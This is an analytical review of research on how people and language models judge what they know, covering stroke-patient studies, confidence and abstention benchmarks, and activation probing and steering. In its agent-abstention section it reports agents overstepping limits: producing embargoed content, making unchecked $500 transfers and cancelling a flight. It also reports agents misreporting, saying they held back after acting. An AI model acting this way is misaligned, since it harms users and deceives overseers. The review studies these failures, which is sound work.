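If people based these predictions only on the strength of a memory, the predictions should improve as memory does. Their accuracy changes little with age, which suggests that something else limits it. But a test with few items can easily miss a moderate improvement. The timing of the judgement matters too. A child who sees only the first word of a pair some time after studying it can try to recall the second word and base her prediction on the result. If even young children can do this, their predictions may have little room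 to improve with age.

Accurate predictions can also come from general knowledge about memory. Healthy older adults and people with early Alzheimer's disease both consider how closely the words in a pair are associated when they predict what they will recall. A person can do this by knowing that "wheel" and "tyre" are easier to remember together than "jaguar" and "flower", without checking whether she has stored either pair.

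### Judgements that patients do not act on

Someone who knows which facts she is likely to forget can use that knowledge to decide what to study. Zortea, de Jou and de Salles (2019), in *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients*, tested whether a stroke can impair the ability to judge what one will remember but not the ability to use that judgement when studying, or the reverse. Twenty patients, ten with damage to the left side of the brain and ten with damage to the right, and 20 healthy people studied 20 word pairs. They then saw the first word of each pair, rated how likely they were to remember the second, and took a recall test. Afterwards, they restudied ten of the pairs for as long as they liked.

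The study measured monitoring in two ways. Relative accuracy, a form of sensitivity, is high if people give higher ratings to the pairs they later recall than to those they forget. Absolute accuracy is closer to calibration and compares the overall level of the ratings with the proportion of pairs recalled. The study measured control by checking whether people spent longer on pairs they had rated as hard to remember, as healthy people generally did.

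Ten patients had no unusual scores. The others varied widely, as the table shows. "L" and "R" stand for damage to the left and right sides of the brain.

| Patient | Damaged area | Unusual result |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | Frontal lobe | Underestimated recall |
| R5 | Basal ganglia | Underestimated recall |
| L5 | Frontal lobe | Studied pairs rated easier for longer |
| L3 | Parietal and occipital lobes | Low relative accuracy; studied pairs rated easier for longer |
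| L2 | Thalamus | Restudy time |
| L7 | Basal ganglia and nearby tissue | Restudy time |
| R8 | Frontal, temporal and parietal lobes | Low accuracy on both monitoring measures; poor word recognition |
| R3 | Frontal lobe | Poor immediate recall |
| R10 | Temporal lobe | Poor word recognition |
| L6 | Deep white matter | Poor word recognition |

Zortea and colleagues see a double dissociation between monitoring and control. R4 and R5 based their study time on their ratings even though the ratings were inaccurate, while L3 and L5 rated the pairs accurately but didn't use the ratings. The evidence from R4 and R5 is weaker than it seems, because they expected to remember too little overall but their relative accuracy was normal. They could still tell the harder pairs from the easier ones, which is all they needed to decide which pairs to study longest. People who expect to forget a lot should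 also study longer in total, but these two patients did not.

L3 is a poor example of the opposite pattern, because the paper lists her relative accuracy as impaired in one place and calls her judgements accurate in another. The remaining example is L5, a 59-year-old woman with frontal damage. Her judgements were accurate and her memory was normal, yet she spent more time on the pairs she thought were easier. Language models could have the same problem if they contain information about their likely errors but don't use it when they answer.

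One patient is weak evidence, especially in a study with so many comparisons. Zortea and colleagues compared each patient with the healthy group on about nine measures and treated a score as impaired if it was unusual at the 5% level. Among 20 healthy people, chance could produce as many as nine such scores. The patients had about 13. The researchers also required a significant difference between a patient's two scores before calling it a dissociation, which makes false positives less likely but does not rule them out. Retesting L5 would help, because a chance result would probably not recur.

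The location of the damage doesn't settle the matter either. R2 and R7 both had damage that included the frontal lobe, and R7's also extended into the temporal and parietal lobes, but neither had any unusual scores. On average, the patients' judgements were about as accurate as those of healthy people. If stroke does affect monitoring or control, it must therefore do so in only some patients. Zortea and colleagues' suggestion that the right side of the brain handles monitoring and the left side control is based on just four patients.

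There is better evidence that people can adjust their behaviour without being able to report why. Fleming and Dolan describe a patient with extensive damage to the left prefrontal cortex who took the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in blue. The patient adjusted normally to the conflict between word and colour but could not report changes in the effort it took. Skilled typists also make small adjustments after errors they haven't noticed, and accept the blame for errors that experimenters secretly add on the screen. Some part of the brain must be detecting the real errors, so these cases show only that control can work without monitoring that people can report.

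Fleming and Dolan think people may be able to control things they can't report on, but should not be able to report on things they can't control. L5 would be a counterexample only if she was unable to use her judgements. She may instead have preferred to practise the easier pairs, or given up on the hard ones. She was moderately depressed, and stroke patients with more depressive symptoms tended to rely less on their judgements when restudying, though this link was not statistically significant. A simple test would be to tell her to spend longest on the pairs she had rated hardest.

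## Tests of what models say they know and when they abstain

Language models can give an answer without being able to judge whether it is right, or judge it well without acting on that judgement. An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), measured models' confidence through token probabilities. Its results suggested that larger models are better at assessing their own knowledge, according to *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026). Companies have since released many models through interfaces that give outsiders only the text, so researchers turned to asking models how confident they are, according to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026).

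Some recent tests still use token probabilities. Others ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, ask it whether it knows the answer, or record whether it declines to answer. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### How a model can know more and judge its knowledge worse

In February 2026, Park, Meyerson and colleagues gave three commercial models trivia questions with short answers (*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*). In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether it knew the answer, yes or no. The model could not see its earlier answer, so its reply was more like a feeling of knowing than a confidence judgement.

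The table converts their percentages into numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right answers | "I know" on these | Wrong answers | "I know" on these | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 927 | 899 (97%) | 73 | 65 (88%) | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 852 | 812 (95%) | 148 | 113 (77%) | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 932 | 786 (84%) | 68 | 36 (53%) | 0.95 |

Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies about whether it knew an answer matched its results 91% of the time, the best of the three, but nearly all of that agreement comes from Gemini answering most questions correctly and nearly always replying "yes". It got 93% of the questions right and replied "yes" for 96% of them. A program that replied "yes" to everything would have matched Gemini's results 93% of the time.

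Type-2 d′ removes this advantage because it treats right and wrong answers separately. Gemini claimed to know 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, so its "yes" is weak evidence that an answer is right. GPT 5.2 made twice as many mistakes but was better at telling what it knew, claiming to know 95% of the answers it got right and 77% of those it got wrong.

GPT 5.2 has a higher d′ than Gemini, but Gemini can still be the better choice for a user. Suppose each model answers only when it says it knows, gaining one point for a right answer and losing one for an error. Gemini then scores 834 points, Claude 750 and GPT 5.2 699, because Gemini's greater knowledge outweighs its weaker monitoring. Claude overtakes Gemini once the penalty for an error reaches about four points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. Claude and GPT 5.2 have almost the same d′,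 but Claude is far more cautious. Per 1,000 questions, Claude said it did not know 146 answers that it got right, compared with 40 for GPT 5.2.

Very accurate models are also hard to rank because they make so few mistakes. With 1,000 questions, the 0.26 gap in d′ between Gemini and GPT 5.2 would be about as large as its standard error, and a convincing gap would require roughly 10,000 questions. Marking errors also affect these models' scores more. If 30 of Gemini's 65 confident mistakes were actually correct answers marked wrong, its d′ would rise to about 1.0, above GPT 5.2's.

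Small open models did worse, and some had the opposite bias. Before any special training, their d′ ranged from 0.04 for Gemma3 4B to 0.64 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama3.2 3B got 54% of the questions right but said it knew only 15% of the answers. It said it didn't know five out of six of the answers it got right, so if it had abstained in those cases, it would have withheld most of its correct answers. Among the three sizes of Qwen2.5, d′ rose with size from 0.20 to 0.29 to 0.64, which fits the suggestion from 2022, though three models from one family are weak evidence.

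None of these scores shows that a model consulted its own knowledge. As Park and colleagues point out, people often report low confidence because a question looks hard, and a model could do the same. Researchers could check this by having a different model predict which questions the first will get wrong. If those predictions were as accurate as the first model's own replies, the replies would show only a general sense of which questions are difficult.

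### Differences between subjects and tasks

A model's confidence can be informative in one subject and nearly useless in another. Cacioli tested four small open models on 8,000 factual questions, using the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the model's confidence. On general trivia, by his measure described earlier, this confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right.

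Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. For Gemma-2, confidence removed 28% of the uncertainty about answers on popular culture but only 8% on science. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-Base, at 33% and 26%. A confidence threshold set using pop-culture questions may therefore screen out far fewer errors in chemistry. The cause is unclear. The science questions may have been more uniform in difficulty, which would make right and wrong answers harder to separate, or the models may assign high probability to wrong answers made up of technical terms that often occur together in text.

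Confidence of this kind is useful even if the model never declines a question, because other software can discard its least confident answers. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, Llama-3-Instruct's accuracy rose from 58% to 83%, overtaking Gemma-2's, which rose from 63% to 80%. Across the four models, those with more informative confidence gained more from this screening.

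A single model's accuracy could also change without a similar change in how well it monitored its own knowledge. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks improbable tokens, made all four models less accurate, but for three of them it hardly changed how informative their confidence was. Llama-3-Base's confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

The exact ranking of the models is less certain, because even after Cacioli corrected his automatic marker, 18% of the answers it rejected were right, and this rate differed between models. All four models have between seven and nine billion weights, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

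Servajean and Servajean tested larger models on tasks with two possible answers, which let them use the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings reflected much, but never all, of the evidence behind the models' answers.

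GPT-5's type-1 d′ for spotting the missing "the" was more than twice that of the other two models, but its efficiency ratio did not differ significantly between the three tasks. Mistral's ratio was 0.20 lower on the missing "the" than on positive and negative sentences. The choice of measure could reverse a ranking. Mistral judging speech and writing had a higher ratio than DeepSeek judging positive and negative sentences, but a smaller type-2 area under the curve, because DeepSeek had the easier task. Comparisons between the models are harder to interpret because GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek did not.

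In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean tested control by telling the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. The models generally gave that answer less readily, and GPT-5 did so in every task. In 23 of 27 comparisons, there was no clear change in the models' d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of sentence apart. Switching answers at random would have lowered d′, so the models seem to have changed mainly the answers they were least sure of. Because the models had no option to abstain, the experiment shows that stated risks affect which answer a model gives, but not that they would make it withhold one.

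### How the scale and the wording change stated confidence

When asked for their confidence as a percentage, models give a small set of round numbers. Dai and Wang asked six models to answer questions from three tests, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of these. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it was right 85% of the time when it did.

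Users can't take these ratings at face value, but the ratings did help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Their type-2 area under the curve ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

Dai and Wang also found that ratings from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than ratings from 0 to 100 for all six models and a seventh added as a check. GPT-5.2's sensitivity, measured in units of d′, rose from 1.84 to 1.92, and Qwen3-30B's from 1.22 to 1.34. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the lowest sensitivity for every model. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models kept to numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's sensitivity dropped to 1.38.

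The habit persists even on unusual scales. GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five for 77% of its ratings on a scale from 0 to 73, compared with 94% on the standard scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the models' ratings fell clearly outside the range.

The comparison of scales has two problems. Dai and Wang also report an efficiency ratio, but their tests did not consist of choices between two alternatives, so Cacioli's objection to using the ratio on open questions applies. For the sensitivity scores, they counted a rating as "high" if it was above a fixed point, either 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. A rating of 95 is above the 90% point on a scale from 0 to 100 but below it on a scale from 60 to 100, where it is only 87.5% of the way up. Some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may therefore come from where the cut-off fell. Comparing areas under the curve for each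 scale would avoid this problem, because the area does not depend on a single cut-off.

Changing the wording had less effect. On general-knowledge questions, telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and swapping the labels at the two ends of the scale lowered its efficiency slightly. The shorter scale kept the same advantage in both cases.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether warnings lower the confidence that models state. They gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, first without a warning and then with three increasingly strong ones. The strongest warning said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that the model should answer cautiously if unsure. Average confidence fell only from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o, from 81% to 80% for GPT-5, and from 90% to 86% for GPT-4o-mini.

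The study treats this as a failure to take uncertainty into account, but the warnings removed no information from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so the models had little reason to become less confident. The experiment would be more informative if the questions left out symptoms or test results that the answer depended on. It does give further evidence of overconfidence, though. Mistral-7B was right on half the questions with an average stated confidence of 99%, whereas GPT-5 was right on 83% with an average of 81%.

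### When there is no right answer to give

A model can state high confidence and still decline to answer, so some tests record only whether it declines. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer or lacked a necessary detail, and others rested on a false premise, depended on opinion or concerned outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

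Training models to reason step by step lowered their abstention scores by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the usual subjects of such training. A plausible reason is that the training consists mostly of problems that have a correct answer and rewards the model for reaching it. Long reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to make assumptions about missing details.

A model may abstain less because it recognises fewer faulty questions or because it is more willing to answer them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports the second explanation, reporting that reasoning models often have internal signs that a problem cannot be solved but fail to say so. Either way, most of *AbstentionBench* is about flaws in the question, which a model can spot without judging its own memory. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the benchmark's scores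 are a poor guide to current models, but its questions are still useful.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues made medical questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows the results as percentages of all 500 questions. A confident wrong choice is one the model made with more than 80% confidence.

| Model | Right on ordinary questions | Abstained when the right option was missing | Confident wrong choices when it was missing |
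|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 38 | 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 37 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 24 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 19 | 19 |

The table leaves out the fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, because the study's figures for it are inconsistent. They show more confident wrong choices than wrong choices in total.

GPT-5 had the most medical knowledge but abstained half as often as GPT-4o. However, its average confidence was 69%, compared with 81% on the ordinary questions, and it was confident in fewer than a quarter of its wrong choices, while GPT-4o was confident in more than two-thirds of its own. GPT-5 may therefore have detected that something was wrong and still picked an option, much as the stroke patient L5 judged word pairs accurately but did not study the hard ones for longer.

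Another possible explanation is the wording of the new option, which said that the information was insufficient. The questions still contained all the information needed to work out the answer, which was missing only from the list. A well-informed student would want to tick "none of the above" and might reasonably reject the new option. GPT-5 may have rejected it too, and chosen the nearest remaining option with low confidence. The study also never offered the abstention option alongside the correct answer, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. The results therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o was better at noticing the missing answer or just more likely to abstain in general.

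A model that declines to answer should ideally indicate whether the question is unclear or the answer is beyond it, so that the user knows whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could make this distinction, using more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. Each model had to reason about the question and then answer it, report that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or report that the answer was beyond its abilities. Even the best models had trouble telling the last two cases apart, and models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at telling them apart.

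This design comes closer to testing self-knowledge than one that treats all refusals the same. But Ren and colleagues are too strict in treating any wrong answer to an answerable question as a failure to recognise a limit. A perfectly calibrated model that answers when it is 80% sure will get 20% of those answers wrong, yet answering is still the right choice under most scoring rules. The test sets no penalty for errors, so a model cannot work out how sure it should be before answering.

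### Agents that should stop

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. Its mistakes can be harder to undo than a wrong answer, and it may discover a reason to stop only partway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent was meant to complete one task in each pair, but the other contained one change that gave it a reason to refuse or ask a question. In one altered task, the agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 version and then summarise it. Although the file was labelled 2024, the official register listed 2025.

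The agent passed a pair only if it got both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. The table gives percentages averaged over eight kinds of problem.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
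| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

The two best models scored almost the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was readier to act and Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious. If each task is treated as a decision between acting and stopping, d′ measures how well a model tells the tasks that call for each apart. Their d′ values are about 1.7 and 1.5, so they differ more in caution than in this ability. Gemini 3 Flash was the least cautious of the three and also worse at telling the tasks apart, with a d′ of about 1.2. These values are rough because an agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to this decision.

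A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the altered version. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. Progress in abstaining therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, and does not follow automatically from greater general ability.

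Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of pairs on average, and worst at handling conflicting evidence, passing 28%. A missing tool blocks the task, but an agent can ignore one side of a contradiction and carry on. Young children have a similar difficulty in the partial-ignorance task, where a plausible answer comes easily to mind.

In many failures, the agent had the relevant information. Where the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign. The model may still have overlooked it, so this figure alone does not show whether the fault was poor monitoring or poor control. The evidence is clearer in some runs, where the models identified the problem in words but did not act on it. GPT-5.4 reported that a document was marked as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected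 content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required checking tool was missing and made $500 transfers anyway.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. On tasks that called for abstention, agents correctly refused or asked a question 60% of the time. In 18% of runs they took no harmful action but did not explain that there was a problem, and in 20% they went ahead with the task. In 3%, they acted and then told the user that they had held back. Seven models cancelled a simulated flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller with no flight.

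Agents refused about as often on tasks that would change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file (63%), as on tasks that only required a report (62%). In the experiment by Servajean and Servajean, by contrast, models became more conservative when the prompt named a risk. Models may respond more readily to stated risks than to risks they have to infer from the task, but the two studies used different models and very different tasks. Adding an explicit warning to half of the *AgentAbstain* tasks would test this explanation.

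The benchmark does little to test whether models know the limits of their own knowledge, because the problems in its tasks are all in the instructions, records and tools, where an agent can detect them by reading carefully. A language model also wrote the tasks, although three people who checked 100 of the pairs each rated at least 94 as well designed. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the agents' final messages, and each model attempted each task only once. These weaknesses matter more for small differences in rank than for the wide gap between acting and abstaining.

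### How often current models guess

The best-known running comparison of current models is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued, as Kalai and colleagues do, that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage guessing. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones to the test's difficult questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a language model generated the first version's 6,000 questions, in six fields, from academic and industry sources.

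The current version of AA-Omniscience dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that most models score lower on this version than on the original because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Results on the published and unpublished questions are almost identical across 86 models, which suggests that models have not gained much from seeing the published ones in training.

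The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The table shows some recent rates. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
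| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gives the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The two rates of 4% come from the page for version 1.1.

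Gemini's low hallucination rates show that when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually declines to answer, but they don't show that it can tell which questions it would get wrong. A model with no ability to monitor its own knowledge could match Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate by declining nine in ten questions at random. If it would get 600 of 1,000 questions right when required to answer them all, it would decline 900, answer 60 correctly and answer 40 wrongly. Its hallucination rate would be 40 out of the 940 questions it declined or got wrong, or 4%. Every abstention lowers the rate, even though the model could have answered most of the questions it declined.

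Some very small models also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%, and Artificial Analysis reported at the time that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier version, at 1%. Models of that size cannot store many facts, so they probably achieve these rates by declining most questions. This may be sensible for a model that knows little, but it takes much less skill than identifying the few gaps in a large body of knowledge.

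A model whose answers are mostly reliable can likewise have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest share of correct answers, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right, a rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, yet about 87% of the answers it gives are right. Because the net score subtracts only one point for each error, it corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a higher threshold might rank the models differently.

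The two rates for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that the effort setting also matters. With more reasoning, the model may find plausible answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, which would fit the finding about reasoning training in *AbstentionBench*. It may also correctly answer some questions it would otherwise have declined. That would raise the rate even if the number of errors stayed the same, because the errors would be divided by a smaller number of questions.

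To learn whether a low rate reflects good monitoring, testers would have to make the models answer the questions they declined, as Koriat and colleagues did with the children who watched the slide show. If Gemini 4 Argon got a much smaller share of the declined questions right than of the ones it chose to answer, its abstentions would be selective. If the two shares were similar, its low rate would mostly reflect a high threshold for answering.

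## Evidence from inside the network

When an agent notes a problem but carries on, its output rarely shows why. The agent may not have connected the problem with the task, or its signal to stop may have been too weak to change what it did. If a model's weights are available, researchers can examine the calculations behind its answer and alter them to see what changes.

### Reading and changing activations

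As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer adds to the values it receives from the layer before, and the final values determine the probability of each possible next token.

To look for signs of an error, researchers record a model's activations just before it answers each of several hundred questions. They note which answers are right, then fit a formula, called a probe, that turns the activations into a single score, high before right answers and low before wrong ones. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the answer will be right.

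A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. An accountant can tell from a shop's receipts that it is losing money even if the owner has never added them up. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

Researchers can do this with steering. They average the activations over questions the model answered with high confidence and subtract the average over questions it answered with low confidence. The difference is a direction, a list of numbers they can add to the activations while the model processes a new question. If the model then abstains less, the direction affects abstention, but it may also affect other things, because the two groups of questions can differ in more than confidence.

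Researchers can also break activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular athlete or an apology. They can then strengthen or weaken individual features.

### How a familiar name can produce a false answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about people it has no information on. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

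The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer.

Changing the features supported this explanation. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they turned them down in the Jordan question, it sometimes responded with words that suggested uncertainty.

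The pathway can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently been enough to make the model try to name one of his papers.

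The evidence comes from a small set of examples in one model, and the explanation is incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan, and other changes worked only at strengths far above the features' normal levels. The researchers were unsure whether the mechanism reflects the model's knowledge of what it knows or just a guess based on the name.

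In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models from one family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, on famous, obscure and invented names. Probes separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with areas under the curve of 0.99 to 1.00. They also separated famous people from obscure but real ones, so the models were not just reacting to odd-looking names.

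The models could recognise a name without having reliable facts about the person. Of 42 famous athletes, the number described correctly in all five attempts was 0 for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. A more lenient marking scheme raised these numbers to 6 and 33. Probes and other measures of the activations were much less consistent at separating right from wrong answers about the athletes than at recognising their names.

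The models also hardly ever acted on the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. They declined only 2 of 2,520 requests to describe an athlete and hedged once, although two-thirds of the names were obscure or invented. The prompt called for a one-sentence answer and did not mention declining, so the models might abstain more often if told that they could.

Whether a model makes something up seems to depend on the kind of fact requested as well as on familiarity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models for 15 kinds of fact about invented subjects, so the right response was always to decline. The models made up answers more often for kinds of fact where a single simple formula can turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across models. Such a formula gives a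 result for any name, including an invented one, which may be why the models declined these questions less often.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They turned difficult factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate".

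In the first phase, models had to choose an option. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen option, after rescaling the probabilities to match the models' accuracy. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right.

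On the 1,000 test questions, GPT-4o's token confidence had an area under the curve of 0.75, so it was a useful guide to which answers were right. The main text gives 0.90, but that figure comes from a separate set of questions used to set the rescaling. Rescaling can't explain the difference because it doesn't change which answers have higher confidence. The lower figure is the relevant one here because the models could later decline the test questions.

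The second phase gave the models the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore 69.1%, only about five percentage points higher than when it had to answer every question.

The table compares the four models, with all figures given as percentages. The fifth column shows an estimate of how many of the declined questions each model would have got right, based on the drop in right answers between the two phases. The last column shows an estimate of how accurate each model would have been if it had declined the same number of questions, but only those with the lowest token confidence.

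| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained | Right on questions it answered | Right on questions it declined (estimate) | Right if it had declined by token confidence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 57 | 69 | 60 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55 | 27 | 57 | 50 | 60 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68 | 82 | 77 | 66 | 86 |
| Qwen 80B | 66 | 44 | 71 | 59 | 78 |

The paper gives slightly higher accuracies on answered questions for Gemma and Qwen, but these don't match its counts of right and wrong answers. The estimates are rough because models sometimes preferred a different option in the second phase, and because the last column assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

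GPT-4o would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, not far below its 69% on the questions it answered. The children who watched the slide show were much more selective about which questions they skipped.

GPT-4o's poor selectivity is largely a failure of control, because its token probabilities contained information that it did not use when deciding whether to answer. Its token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a type-2 d′ of about 0.9, compared with only about 0.3 for its choices to answer or abstain. Its monitoring was also far from perfect, so even if it had made full use of token confidence, nearly a fifth of its answers would have been wrong.

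If the penalty for each wrong answer were one point, GPT-4o would have scored 27 points per 100 questions by answering everything but only 17 by abstaining as it did. Abstaining as it did would have scored higher than both answering everything and answering nothing only if the penalty were between about 1.5 and 2.2 points.

A rise of 10 percentage points in token confidence made GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to abstain. Token confidence predicted abstention better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easy it was to find related information on Wikipedia. But it removed only about 11% of the uncertainty about whether GPT-4o would abstain, so much of the decision depended on something else.

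Models may decide whether to abstain partly by assessing their own answers. The confidence ratings they gave in words helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence. But these ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with areas under the curve of 0.53 to 0.60. If models rely partly on such a weak signal, they will decline many questions that they would have answered correctly.

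Another possible reason is the prompt, which included the warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one. It also instructed the models to abstain if they didn't see a clearly correct option, adding that it was better to be safe than sorry. A model might have abstained because it treated the question as faulty rather than because it had low confidence in its own knowledge. The experiment can't separate these reasons, since low confidence in all four options could result from either.

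#### Steering a model towards or away from abstention

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. They built the steering direction from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. Because all 50 answers were correct, the direction didn't simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

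Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Activations in the middle layers therefore had a large causal effect on whether the model abstained.

Steering had much less effect on accuracy. Gemma got 59.2% of the questions it answered right when it abstained most, and 53.7% when it abstained least. At the lowest abstention rate, it answered about 60 more questions in every 100 than at the highest, and got roughly half of those extra questions right. Steering therefore worked mainly like a change in the threshold for answering, with only a weak tendency to make Gemma abstain on the questions it was likely to get wrong.

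Calling this direction "confidence" is also debatable. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by subtracting the model's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in the best real option. Between the groups, average confidence in the best option differed by 35 percentage points and confidence in abstaining by 15. The direction could therefore partly represent "choose option five". Kumaran and colleagues built it this way because steering directions tend to work best in the setting they come from. A direction built from the first phase, which had no option to abstain, would be a cleaner test.

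Kumaran and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of steering's effect came from shifting confidence between the real options and the abstention option, option five. But Gemma abstains when option five has the highest probability, and their measure of the shift includes that probability. A rise in it is almost the same thing as abstaining, so it can't explain much about why Gemma abstains.

Other evidence from Gemma suggests that abstention depends on more than confidence. Activations recorded in the first phase predicted which questions the model would later decline, with an area under the curve of 0.77 even after the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence. The researchers don't know what this extra information is. It does not seem to be information about which answers are right, because a probe for correctness did not help predict abstention once they accounted for confidence.

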